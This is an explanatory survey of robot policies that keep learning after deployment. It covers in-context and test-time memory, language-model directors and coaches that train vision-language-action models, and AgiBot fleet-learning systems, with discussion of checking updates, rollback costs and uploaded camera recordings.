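A robot that adapts without changing its trained weights can't overwrite its old skills, so nobody has to retest them after every lesson. One way to do this is *in-context reinforcement learning*, where the policy's input includes a record of its earlier attempts and their outcomes, which it uses to choose its next actions. If the box-folding robot pressed a flap near the edge and failed, it can start the next attempt by pressing near the hinge.

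### Training a policy to use its own history

Most VLAs have never trained on such a record, so they have to learn what to do with it. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, build on a 2022 method called Algorithm Distillation. Researchers first train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and save its attempts in order, from the clumsy early ones to the better late ones. A second model then learns to predict each action from everything before it, by minimising

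−Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, instruction, Cₜ)

where Cₜ is the history up to step t. Because the attempts improve over time, the model learns how behaviour changes after failures and successes. On a new task, its own attempts become the history, and it should continue the pattern of improvement.

For each chunk of actions, VLRLA's model receives features of the current images and instruction, the robot's position, the previous chunk, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an attempt. It processes a few chunks at a time and keeps the internal features it computed for earlier chunks as its memory, which lasts from one attempt to the next. In the main version, π0.5 stays frozen, and a small trained module uses the memory to adjust the features that π0.5's backbone passes to its action expert. No weights change during use.

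The team trained the module on histories from six simulated tasks. Success on those tasks averaged 66.2 per cent, compared with 48.6 for π0.5 alone. On six tasks outside the training set it averaged 60.6 per cent, compared with 53.3 for π0.5 and 60.8 for a version fine-tuned with GRPO.

For a real arm, people helped create the histories. The robot first placed fruit in a bowl or on a plate by itself. An operator then controlled the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, then all of it. The software joined one randomly chosen attempt from each stage to form a history. The table shows success over four successive attempts, with 15 runs per fruit.

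| Fruit | π0.5 | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 47% | 40% | 53% | 53% | 60% |
| Starfruit | 40% | 27% | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| Grape | 53% | 60% | 47% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 47% | 42% | 49% | 60% | 62% |

By the fourth attempt, the robot had seven more successes in 45 runs than π0.5, but chance could explain the difference. The improvement across attempts may also have little to do with learning from mistakes. Training always put unaided attempts first and expert ones last, and chose them independently, so the model could learn to act better on its fourth attempt regardless of what happened in the first three. That would also explain the weak first attempts, since about two thirds of the unaided attempts in the training data had failed.

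A second experiment avoids this problem. The robot had to put a power adapter on a plate, but the instruction didn't specify whether the green or the yellow plate would earn the reward. In training, the team paired the same first attempt with opposite rewards. After a reward of 1, the next demonstrations used the same plate, and after a reward of 0, they used the other one. Across 44 runs, the success rate rose after the first reward. A policy that ignored the reward would have succeeded only about half the time. However, the robot only had to learn which of the two plates earned the reward, and it already knew how to reach both.

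### Weights that last for one rollout

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, store the history in weights that change while the robot moves. They add a small network to each of the 16 layers in the action head of GR00T N1.7. At every time step, each layer turns its current input into a key K, a value V and a query Q. The software then takes one gradient step that moves the small network f towards answering K with V:

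W_new = W_old − η∇‖f(K; W_old) − V‖²

It feeds Q to the updated network and passes the output to the rest of the model. Suppose f multiplies its input by W, which starts at 0, and η is 0.25. If the robot encounters K = 1 with V = 2 twice, W rises to 1 and then to 1.5. A later query of 1 returns 1.5, which is closer to the stored value of 2 than the original output of 0.

Only these *fast weights* change during use. They reset to the same learned values at the start of each rollout, so nothing they store while the robot folds one box carries over to the next. The update records what happened without using a reward, and earlier training determines how the policy responds. RoboTTT therefore works like a memory, even though some of its weights change.

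Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the history is. Jiang and colleagues pretrained the model on sequences of up to 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. Lengthening the sequences from 1,000 to 8,000 steps raised the average score on three assembly tasks from 43.9 to 71.5 per cent. On the longest task, which had ten stages and lasted over five minutes, RoboTTT finished two of ten attempts and the other policies finished none. But history can also make a policy perform worse. When the team gave ordinary GR00T one earlier camera frame, its score on a toy-car task fell from 57 to 39.5 per cent.

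RoboTTT can also use a video as its history. After watching one video of a person building an unfamiliar circuit by hand, the robot built the same circuit in six of ten trials, while a model with a simpler recurrent memory succeeded in none.

The most useful idea for learning from corrections is RoboTTT's DAgger Distillation. Like Sirius, RoboTTT doesn't copy the robot's mistakes before a person takes over, but its fast weights still record them, so the model learns which correction follows which mistake. With 100 corrected runs, this raised RoboTTT's score by 36 per cent. Imitating the corrections alone raised the scores of the two models with memory by an average of 13 per cent. In one rollout, the trained robot missed a screw twice, realigned the drill each time and then succeeded without human help.

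Shi, Tang and colleagues report that VLRLA beat RoboTTT by 63.4 to 58.2 per cent across their 12 simulated tasks. However, they had to write their own version of RoboTTT and gave it no rewards, so this is weak evidence about the original system. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) proposes using fast weights more narrowly, to store only what the robot can't recover from its current observation or a separate memory.

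### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

General-purpose language models already adapt to new instructions without retraining, and some can now control a robot directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Wenbo Zhang, Kaixuan Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, without fine-tuning it for robots. Astra received camera images and the positions of the arms and chose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary planning software worked out the joint movements.

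Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same tools. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the robot policies, on the benchmark's five groups of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
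| Long | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no robot policy reached 5 per cent. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 per cent of the time. In another task, Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Astra also had an advantage because its prompt described each task and its scoring stages, while the robot policies had no such text.

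These results suggest that general knowledge can replace robot training for deciding which object to move and where, but not yet for precise contact. Astra also did not learn well from examples. Its overall success fell when the researchers added one demonstration from a different layout to its input. In selected attempts, it corrected its movements after seeing what had happened, but it had no memory of earlier attempts in these tests.

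*LEAF* (2026) tested whether such models fix their own failures. Astra solved 50.0 per cent of 120 cases on the first attempt and 86.7 per cent within three. Three independent attempts at each case, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would solve 87.5 per cent without any learning. Repetition alone would solve fewer because the cases differ in difficulty, but it probably accounts for some of the gain.

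Astra and a VLA have complementary weaknesses. The robotics company Galbot let Astra share control with the VLA π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks (Galbot Team, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026).

### Updating the policy along with its director

A language model that directs a VLA can plan, notice mistakes and try another method. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Xilun Zhang, Maggie Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the director can work around a frozen policy's weaknesses but can't fix them. For example, if the task is to put a coffee cup in a bin and the VLA can't grasp the cup, the director can rephrase the instruction or use a scripted grasp. If those fail too, the robot can't complete the task, whatever the director plans.

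Their system, ROBO-COP, therefore updates both. The director, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes short programs that call scripted movements, object detection or π0.5. After each attempt, it adds what worked and what failed to a text memory. The software records every movement, scripted or learned, in the format that π0.5 trains on. The policy then improves in five steps:

1. One model reads the program's log, divides the attempt into skills such as "pick up the coffee cup" and judges each one. A second model checks six video frames. A skill becomes training data only if both accept it, but the whole attempt need not have succeeded.
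2. A controller, also a language model, looks at the data and recent failures and decides whether to train. It names up to four skills that training should improve.
3. The software fine-tunes a new version of π0.5 on all the data so far, starting from the original weights.
4. The robot tries the new version for up to 25 attempts, with the old one as a fallback. The new version takes over only if its target skills work and neither overall success nor any previously adopted skill with enough data has fallen by more than 10 percentage points.
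5. The software marks any advice in the memory against using π0.5 as unverified. Otherwise, the director might keep avoiding a grasp that the new version can do.

The team ran 100 attempts at each of ten simulated tasks and then tested the results in 50 new scenes per task.

| System | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 28.0% |
| Director with frozen π0.5 | 64.8% |
| Director, with π0.5 retrained every 30 attempts and no checks | 65.8% |
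| ROBO-COP | 73.8% |

ROBO-COP's 9-point gain over the frozen-policy system overstates the benefit of updating the policy. On a block-sorting task, the frozen-policy system succeeded in 61 per cent of its learning attempts but only 6 per cent of its test attempts, which started with the memory it had after its performance declined late in learning. Without this task, ROBO-COP's average advantage is 4.0 points. ROBO-COP also led by 5.5 points on the four tasks where it had kept the original π0.5, so a better policy can't explain that lead. On the three tasks that π0.5 could already do alone, ROBO-COP scored 80.0 per cent and the frozen-policy system 89.3. Two of those tasks had new policy versions that passed every check, but 25 attempts are too few to detect a moderate decline reliably.

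The evidence for checking updates is stronger. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 new versions. On four tasks it rejected the first new version, and on three of these the system without checks did worse than the frozen policy. In tests on a real arm, average success over three tasks rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent. All of the gain came from the one task with an accepted update, where success rose from 35 to 70 per cent in 20 trials. On another task, the controller skipped training. When the researchers trained the policy anyway, success fell from 40 to 20 per cent.

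### A coach that names the next step

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, argue that a policy often has the skills for a long task but doesn't begin the next skill. They tested two policies that succeeded at 79 and 86 per cent of single-skill tasks in a simulated kitchen. On long tasks the policies often stalled, and after 97 per cent of stalls they made no progress in the next 320 steps. An instruction that named only the next step of the task made them 4.6 times as likely to complete it, but the success rate rose only from about 3 to 13 per cent, so most stalls remained unsolved. Some of these stalls may resemble the task islands that Wang and colleagues found, where the robot can't start a skill from its current position.

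The coach is Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model. Before every chunk of actions, it processes the camera images and picks the first unfinished step from a prepared list. The team keeps the attempts that the simulator counts as successes and replaces the coach's instructions with the original instruction for the whole task. It then trains a world action model on these attempts and on human demonstrations. Training updates only the attention layers in the part of the model that predicts video, while the part that produces actions stays frozen. After training, the robot works without the coach.

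| Version of the policy | Success on 18 long tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training, no coach | 47.4% |
| Before training, with a live coach | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach uses images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The live coach lowered success because it redirected attempts that the policy would have completed alone. In a separate test, naming the wrong step was worse than leaving the instruction unchanged. These mistakes do less harm during data collection because the team discards failed attempts. Replacing the instructions is essential, because without it training on coached attempts reached only 51.7 per cent, no better than training on the policy's own successes.

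### A teacher that can take control

*ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more control over movement. GPT-6 Astra chooses a subtask such as "Left arm: Grasp red block", and π0.5 proposes 50 actions. Astra can accept some of them, edit them or move the arm itself. Another language model later labels the parts of each attempt that worked. π0.5 trains on those parts, which include Astra's corrections and π0.5's own movements after it regains control. Nearly half of the possible starting points for training examples come from attempts that failed overall.

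After three rounds of 200 attempts, Astra and the updated π0.5 succeeded in 49.4 per cent of tests on ten RoboDojo tasks, compared with 29.7 per cent for Astra with the initial π0.5. The number of steps Astra controlled per attempt also fell from 188 to 100. But success at putting pens in a holder fell from 35 to 5 per cent. The test layouts came from the set used to collect training data, so the results don't show how well the pair would do in unfamiliar scenes.

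Cai and colleagues then restored one old component at a time and repeated 100 of the tests. The complete system scored 52 per cent. It scored 41 with the old prompts and 50 with free-form instructions in place of a standard list of skills. With π0.5's old weights it scored 29, which is more direct evidence for updating the policy than ROBO-COP's averages. The system is also designed to revise the prompts and the skill list after every round, but these stayed fixed during the reported training, so the experiment doesn't test the full loop.

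In all three systems, the language model's own weights stay fixed. They differ in what else changes and in who supplies the feedback.

| System | Who judges success | Who proposes corrections | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBO-COP | Language models judge each skill and the whole attempt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, through programs and instructions | Part of π0.5 |
| ESI | The simulator for whole attempts, a language model for segments | GPT-6 Astra, through instructions and direct control | All of π0.5 |
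| CoachSI | The simulator | Qwen3.8-27B, by choosing the next step | Attention layers in the video predictor |

Outside simulation, ESI and CoachSI would need a person or a learned reward model to judge success.

### Wrong diagnoses

A supervising model's errors depend on what it has to judge. In Kwon and colleagues' work, GPT-5 mini failed to judge the size and timing of movement errors, but CoachSI's coach had the easier task of picking a step from a list. On stalled attempts, the coach achieved 91 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices gave, using images alone.

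Written records can mislead a judge too. In one ROBO-COP attempt, the model that read the log accepted a grasp, but the video showed the gripper closing in empty air above the cup. In ESI, a separate reviewer of prompt changes held back a proposed rule about adjusting the gripper's height and point of contact when pushing a keyboard. Astra was already making those adjustments in the recorded attempt, so the missing rule probably wasn't the cause of the failure.

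A wrong diagnosis can also outlast the attempt if the system writes it into memory. When ROBO-COP tries out a bad version of π0.5, the director may record that π0.5 can't grasp a block. That advice would remain after the software restored the better version, so the software also revises the memory after rejecting an update.

### How long the lessons last

ROBO-COP's text memory holds 8,000 characters, perhaps 1,300 words, so new advice eventually has to replace old advice. The fruit version of VLRLA was trained on sequences of four attempts and the plate version on sequences of up to six, which is little preparation for a shift of 160 boxes that take three minutes each. RoboTTT's longest training sequences are shorter than the six minutes that two of these boxes would take.

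Clearing a policy's memory can remove its ability to do a task as well as its latest lessons. When Shi, Tang and colleagues erased the history of a simpler version of VLRLA, its success on two simulated tasks fell to nearly zero, because the policy had come to depend on the memory to perform them. Loading the saved history from one run into another run of the same task raised initial success from about 55 to 70 per cent on one task and from 65 to 85 on the other.

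If a robot has to retain a lesson without a saved memory, the lesson must go into the trained weights, which brings back the risk of forgetting. ROBO-COP limits this risk by restarting from the original π0.5 and checking earlier skills. ESI continues from its latest weights but replays old data. In its third round, 60 per cent of the training data comes from new attempts, 24 per cent from the second round and 16 per cent from the first.

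### Speed and cost

In the RoboDojo evaluation, Astra could make up to 100 decisions per attempt, each requiring a call to a large model. The Galbot Team found that the resulting delays limit practical control. Slow decisions are a particular problem when objects move by themselves, and Astra missed a target on a conveyor belt.

The computing bill is also large. When Astra controlled the robot directly, the Galbot Team used 1.13 billion tokens over 50 RoboDojo attempts, or about 23 million per attempt. Sharing control with π0.5 reduced this to about 12 million. At an assumed average price of 20 cents per million tokens, direct control would cost about $4.50 per attempt, far more than a company could pay to have a box folded.

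Moving lessons into the policy's weights also reduces how often the policy needs help during an attempt. ESI's training cut the number of times Astra had to correct a movement from 27 to 16 per attempt. CoachSI used 43 queries per attempt with its live coach, and its trained policy needs none.

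## Fleets of robots that keep learning in use

When many robots run the same policy, what the policy learns from one robot's failure can be used by all of them as soon as they load the new weights. Three systems from 2026 train vision-language-action models this way. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) described the basic system, scalable online post-training, in January. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed in the spring with LWD, a reinforcement learning method for fleets. Later in the year, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Collective Experience Learning, a method run on up to 96 robots at once. All three projects used robots from the Chinese company AgiBot, whose researchers took part in each, so the evidence comes from one manufacturer and its partners.

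### One failed attempt, from robot to fleet

Suppose a robot is packing a phone into its box. It rests the lid on the box at an angle, and the lid topples off. An operator marks the attempt as a failure and resets the scene. The attempt then goes through four stages:

1. The robot's computer has saved the camera images, joint positions and actions. It sends the whole attempt to the cloud as one record.
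2. A central program, the *learner*, adds the record to a store of experience from all the robots.
3. The learner keeps drawing small batches from this store, often mixed with older data, and adjusts the policy's weights.
4. After a set number of training steps, the learner publishes the new weights. In SOP and LWD, each robot loads them between attempts, so its policy doesn't change halfway through a task.

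In an eight-hour run of LWD with 16 robots, a typical attempt was ready for training 41 seconds after it ended, and new weights took 38 seconds to reach a robot. In RECAP, by comparison, the policy can stay the same for days.

The three systems handle the toppling lid differently. With HG-DAgger, SOP learns from an operator who takes over before the lid falls. LWD gives the failed attempt a reward of zero and lowers the reward it predicts for the actions that led to the failure. Collective Experience Learning uses the seconds before the failure to find successful attempts at the same step, and never copies the failed actions.

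The robots in all of these systems work without waiting for one another. Yu and colleagues replayed the logs of their 96-robot run as if each policy update had to wait for one attempt from every robot. Under that rule, the fleet would have collected only 33 per cent as many attempts.

### SOP: corrections within minutes

Pan and colleagues tested SOP with HG-DAgger and RECAP. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. All ten shared one policy, which started from π0.5 and 160 hours of demonstrations of these tasks.

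The learner gives each type of task an equal share of the training data, so the four grocery robots can't crowd out the others. Within a task, the share of new data is

exp(αL_new) / [exp(αL_new) + exp(L_old)]

where L_new and L_old are the policy's recent losses on new and old data, and α is greater than 1. With α = 1.5 and losses of 0.4 and 0.2, new data make up 60 per cent. As the policy learns to fit the new data, the share falls back towards half. The software keeps it between 20 and 80 per cent.

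After three hours, SOP with HG-DAgger succeeded in 94 per cent of grocery trials, 96 per cent of laundry trials and 98 per cent of box trials. According to AGIBOT (2026), the grocery result was 33 per cent better than the pretrained policy. Both learning methods did better with SOP than without it. The robots also typically finished about twice as many attempts per hour, although this count includes failed attempts.

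HG-DAgger beat RECAP, especially on groceries. But this version of RECAP kept the value function fixed while the policy changed, so the value estimates became less relevant as training went on.

Pan and colleagues also compared online practice with more demonstrations, starting from a policy trained on half of their data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. The SOP run probably used four robots, which would make up to 12 robot-hours. This is some of the most direct evidence that online data can help more than extra demonstrations. However, the extra demonstrations weren't aimed at the policy's own failures, so the test doesn't rule out an easier offline remedy. Policies with more pretraining data also finished with higher success rates, so online practice didn't make up for having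 less of it.

### LWD: learning values from mixed experience

LWD trains one policy for eight tasks. Four are grocery tasks, and the other four (brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes) take three to five minutes each. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise.

Training starts with offline reinforcement learning on 652.5 hours of data: 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Then 16 robots practise for four hours, which adds about 60 robot-hours. During this stage, each training batch is about half old data and half new.

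In such a mixture, very good and very bad actions can follow the same situation. LWD's critic, Q(s, a), scores a chunk of 30 actions, or one second of movement, in situation s. A second network predicts the distribution of these scores over the actions in the stored data for that situation. It divides the scores into 201 bins, as RECAP's value function does. Wang and colleagues call this *distributional implicit value learning*.

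The critic then learns from the target

target = reward during the chunk + γ³⁰ × (quantile q of the scores in the next situation)

Suppose 60 per cent of the recorded ways to grip a teapot score 0.2 and the other 40 per cent score 0.9. The average is 0.48, which matches neither group. With q = 0.86, the quantile is 0.9, so an action that brings the robot to the teapot gets credit for the good grips available there. The method uses only grips in the stored data, because a critic's estimates can be far too high for untried actions.

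A high quantile can still pick out scores that are too high by mistake. LWD therefore lowers q when the predicted scores are widely spread:

q = q_base − 0.3H

where H is the entropy of the distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The base value is 0.6 offline and 0.9 online. In the teapot example H is about 0.13, so q is 0.56 offline and 0.86 online, and the situation's value rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The method is therefore cautious with old recordings and more optimistic during practice, when the robots soon find out whether a grip works.

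With γ = 0.9999, a success five minutes away keeps 41 per cent of its value. In the offline stage, the targets for long tasks also extend ten chunks ahead instead of one, so information about a success spreads back through the task faster.

### Turning the critic's gradient into training targets

The critic's gradient shows how a small change to an action would change its score. For example, it may show that moving the gripper two millimetres to the left would help. But following this gradient back through all the steps in which the flow-matching policy in training turns noise into actions is slow and unstable. RECAP avoids this by reducing the value estimate to a positive or negative mark. LWD keeps the direction of the gradient by using a method called *Q-learning with adjoint matching*:

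1. A frozen copy of the initial policy turns noise into a chunk of actions, and the software records the intermediate stages.
2. The critic supplies the gradient of its score for the finished chunk.
3. The software carries this gradient back along the frozen policy's path, which gives a correction g(w) for each stage w.
4. The policy in training learns to match the target velocity

v_target = v_frozen + c(w)g(w)

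where c(w) sets the size of the correction at that stage. Each target is an ordinary regression target, much like those in the policy's original flow-matching training.

In theory, this training leads to

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_frozen(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

With λ = 2, the value used in the experiments, a policy would go from choosing the good teapot grip 40 per cent of the time to 49 per cent. This change is small, but a four-minute task has about 240 chunks in which the policy can improve.

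| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% |
| LWD before online practice | 97% | 79% |
| LWD after online practice | 99% | 91% |

LWD averaged 95 per cent across the eight tasks, and RECAP and HG-DAgger averaged 85. These averages combine two kinds of score. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails, while each step of a long task earns 1 point, or half a point if the robot was clumsy or needed a second try. A score of 91 per cent for making tea could therefore mean that the robot finished every pot but was clumsy on some steps, or that it failed about one step in eleven.

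LWD also trained on the failure exploration and older attempts, which the other methods didn't receive. Comparing LWD before and after online practice avoids this problem and shows a gain of 12 points on the long tasks. With a conventional value function that predicts a single number, online practice added only 6 points, from 72 to 78. Keeping q fixed during the offline stage lowered the average over all eight tasks from 88 to 84 per cent. The fleet's data therefore helped, but how much depended heavily on the value function.

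### Collective Experience Learning: failures as search queries

Yu and colleagues use a simpler learning rule with no value function. The policy copies the fleet's successful attempts, and failures determine which parts it practises most.

When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from near the end. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show what happened after the mistake. A frozen copy of the policy's image encoder turns the images from each moment into a list of numbers, and the software adds the joint positions. It then searches every stored success for the stretch that matches best, keeping events in the same order but allowing for the successful robot moving as slowly as half the speed. It selects the ten best matches and extends each by one second at both ends.

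For the toppled lid, the search finds moments when other robots placed the lid correctly. Every stored chunk has a priority, which sets how often it appears in training. After each search, the software updates it:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the chunk inside a match

A chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If a match covers it completely, its priority rises to 1.44, while the priority of a chunk outside the matches falls to 0.44. The policy then trains on the matched chunk 3.3 times as often as on the unmatched one. After a second failure at the same point, this ratio is almost six.

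Yu and colleagues analyse this rule in a simplified task with independent stages, where the benefit of copying a successful example is proportional to the square of the stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20 per cent of the time therefore helps 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5 per cent of the time. But the search covers only the last few seconds. If a badly placed charger stops the lid from closing two minutes later, the software will find good examples of closing lids, not of placing chargers.

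The team trained a separate π0 policy for each of five tasks, first on demonstrations and then with HG-DAgger. The fleet then practised for seven to eight hours per task. Each result below comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots practising | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After fleet practice | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
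| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Starting from the same corrected policies, RL Token and RECAP averaged 85.0 and 85.8 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for the fleet's policies. The fleet's larger amount of data could explain much of the difference. RL Token used only 30 to 100 practice attempts per task, all on one robot, and RECAP used between 48 and 559 new attempts, while the fleet made 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot packaging run.

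In tests with 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method, with the search, reached a success rate of 86.7 per cent. When the policy copied all successes equally, it reached 64.2 per cent, below the 79.2 per cent it started from. Without the extra second on each side of a match, the success rate fell to 57.5 per cent.

More frequent updates didn't always help. Publishing new weights every 500 training steps worked better than publishing them every 100 steps (75.0 per cent) or every 1,500 (80.0 per cent). SOP publishes every 25 steps and LWD every 50, although a training step isn't the same amount of learning in each system.

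### What more robots add

In SOP's grocery tests, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80 per cent success, two took 127 and four took 72. Pan and colleagues call this speedup near-linear, but with a linear speedup four robots would have taken about 43 minutes. The four robots reached the target sooner but used more robot time in total, 4.8 robot-hours compared with 2.9 for the single robot. After three hours, the four robots had reached 92.5 per cent success and the single robot 80.5 per cent.

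Yu and colleagues tested larger fleets on phone packaging, with the same practice time for each robot.

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after practice | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

The policy started at 79.2 per cent, so practice with four or eight robots made it worse. The team suggests that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match the failures. Another possible cause is that this stage didn't replay the original demonstrations or corrections. Other studies have found that such replay protects existing skills. The last increase, from 64 to 96 robots, added only four successes in 120 trials, a gain that could be due to chance.

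Larger fleets supplied both more attempts and more variety between robots. A test of eight robots practising twelve times as long would help to separate the effects of the two, but neither study includes such a test.

Training on human corrections didn't scale as steadily with fleet size. On stool assembly, HG-DAgger with one robot reduced success from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent. Success reached 80 per cent with four or eight robots, then fell back to 63.3 with 16. Yu and colleagues suspect that the single-robot policy became too specialised to one robot and one operator, and that people couldn't supervise the larger fleet closely enough. Their version copied only the corrections, whereas Sirius and Pixel-UMI did better when they also trained on the robot's own good actions.

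#### Keeping 96 robots running

During the 96-robot run, which lasted almost eight hours including lunch, the team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Some faults had a common cause. For example, four robots stopped when a computer ran out of memory. If faults with a common cause are counted as one problem, a new problem occurred every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted only the affected robots, so the faults took up just 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours, or 1.3 per cent. If the whole fleet had restarted for five minutes each time, the team would have lost 14 per cent of the attempts.

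A restarted robot must also ignore any action that the cloud computed before the fault, since its arm may now be somewhere else. The software labels every message with the process that requested it and discards those from before the fault.

On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break. Faults caused very little of this idle time. Most of the idle robots were probably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

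### What people still did

Yu and colleagues describe their method as learning without further expert actions, which is accurate for the final stage. It isn't learning without people.

| System | Before online learning | Human control during online learning | Outcome labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 160 hours of demonstrations | Corrections when needed | Needed for RECAP | People |
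| LWD | 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours of failure exploration | Corrections when needed | Needed for every attempt | Needed between attempts |
| Collective Experience Learning | Demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections | None | People, for every attempt | People |

For phone packaging, the HG-DAgger data contained 978 attempts, and people controlled the robot for 58 per cent of the recorded time. Across the five tasks, human corrections raised the average success rate from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent. Autonomous practice then raised it to 97.3 per cent, removing 86 per cent of the remaining failures.

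The 96 robots finished 24 attempts a minute. If labelling and resetting took one minute per attempt, the work would occupy 24 people full-time. Both jobs need less skill than steering a two-armed robot, but the labour still grows with the fleet. A working factory might avoid some of it, since a correctly packed phone can move down the line and the next one can take its place, but failed attempts would still need clearing up.

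### From company trials to customers

All these scores come from set tasks with known objects and people close by. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a hypothetical home robot that makes tea in the morning and cocktails at night, on a counter slightly higher than the one in the lab, but the reported tests didn't take place in customers' homes. AGIBOT's *SOP* (2026) describes robots that improved within hours in unfamiliar surroundings, but gives no success rates for them. It also reports more than 36 hours of operation without human intervention, which is evidence of endurance on a task the robots had already practised.

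Some customers do have robots that learn at work, but the learning is more local. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), based on a media release, describes a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team. Workers show its robots a task, watch them try it and correct them on the spot. At a plastics business, the robots look after 3D printers overnight, and staff have used the system to automate washing, curing and drying. Another customer uses three robots to take apart old hard drives. The article gives no success rates and mentions no policy shared between customers. Teaching a robot at one site is useful even without such sharing, and mistakes made there don't spread to other sites.

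### Checking an update and taking it back

None of the three training procedures tests new weights before the robots start using them. That is reasonable during practice, when operators are ready to stop a robot. When the robots work for customers, any of these procedures could send a harmful update to every site within minutes.

A fleet can test updates quickly. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 435 trials of each version of the policy. One robot would need almost 22 hours to run 435 three-minute trials of one version, but 96 robots could finish them in about 15 minutes, not counting resets.

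A company could also release each update to a few robots first. Ten robots using the new version would complete 435 attempts in a little over two hours. An update that lowered success by five percentage points would cause about 22 extra failures in that time. If all 96 robots had switched at once, the update would cause about 210.

The fleet's average success rate isn't enough to check an update, because the average could rise while the weakest site gets worse. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts while two others failed in most of theirs. A policy shared across tasks needs a separate check for each task, because in the average, an improvement at making tea can hide a loss at packing shoes. Pan and colleagues leave open how to keep adding skills without forgetting earlier ones. Using a separate policy for each task, as in Collective Experience Learning, limits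 a bad update to one task but prevents training on one task from improving another.

Restoring the old weights does not fully reverse an update, because attempts made with the bad version are still in the data store and the critic may have trained on them. A failure wrongly labelled as a success is especially harmful in Collective Experience Learning, because later searches can select it repeatedly. That system's software records which policy version produced each action, and LWD keeps numbered snapshots of its data. Both features would help engineers find the affected attempts and retrain without them.

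SOP and LWD send new weights to each robot, so reversing an update means sending the old weights to every robot again. Collective Experience Learning runs the policy on cloud servers, so replacing it there changes the whole fleet at once. A failure of those servers or of the connection would also stop every robot, and the 1.3 per cent fault figure doesn't include that risk.

### Recordings from homes and workplaces

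The learner needs the robot's camera images, so all three systems upload them for complete attempts. A phone-packaging attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of three uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel images for each of its 3,500 steps. The system therefore seems to upload the small images that the policy uses, not the full-size ones. At this rate, the 96 robots would have produced about 15 terabytes in one day. Even the small images can show people in a room or an unreleased product on a workbench.

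Running the policy on the robot keeps live images on site, but the learner still receives the recordings afterwards. Cropping can remove some of the surroundings. Yu and colleagues cropped the head camera's view to focus on the work area in four of their five tasks, all except phone packaging. A company could also train on each customer's computers, but then one customer's robots would not learn from another's failures.

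If a household withdraws its permission, the company can delete the recording, but policies already trained on it will keep whatever they learned. To remove that influence with certainty, the company would have to go back to weights saved before they were trained on the recording and train again without it.
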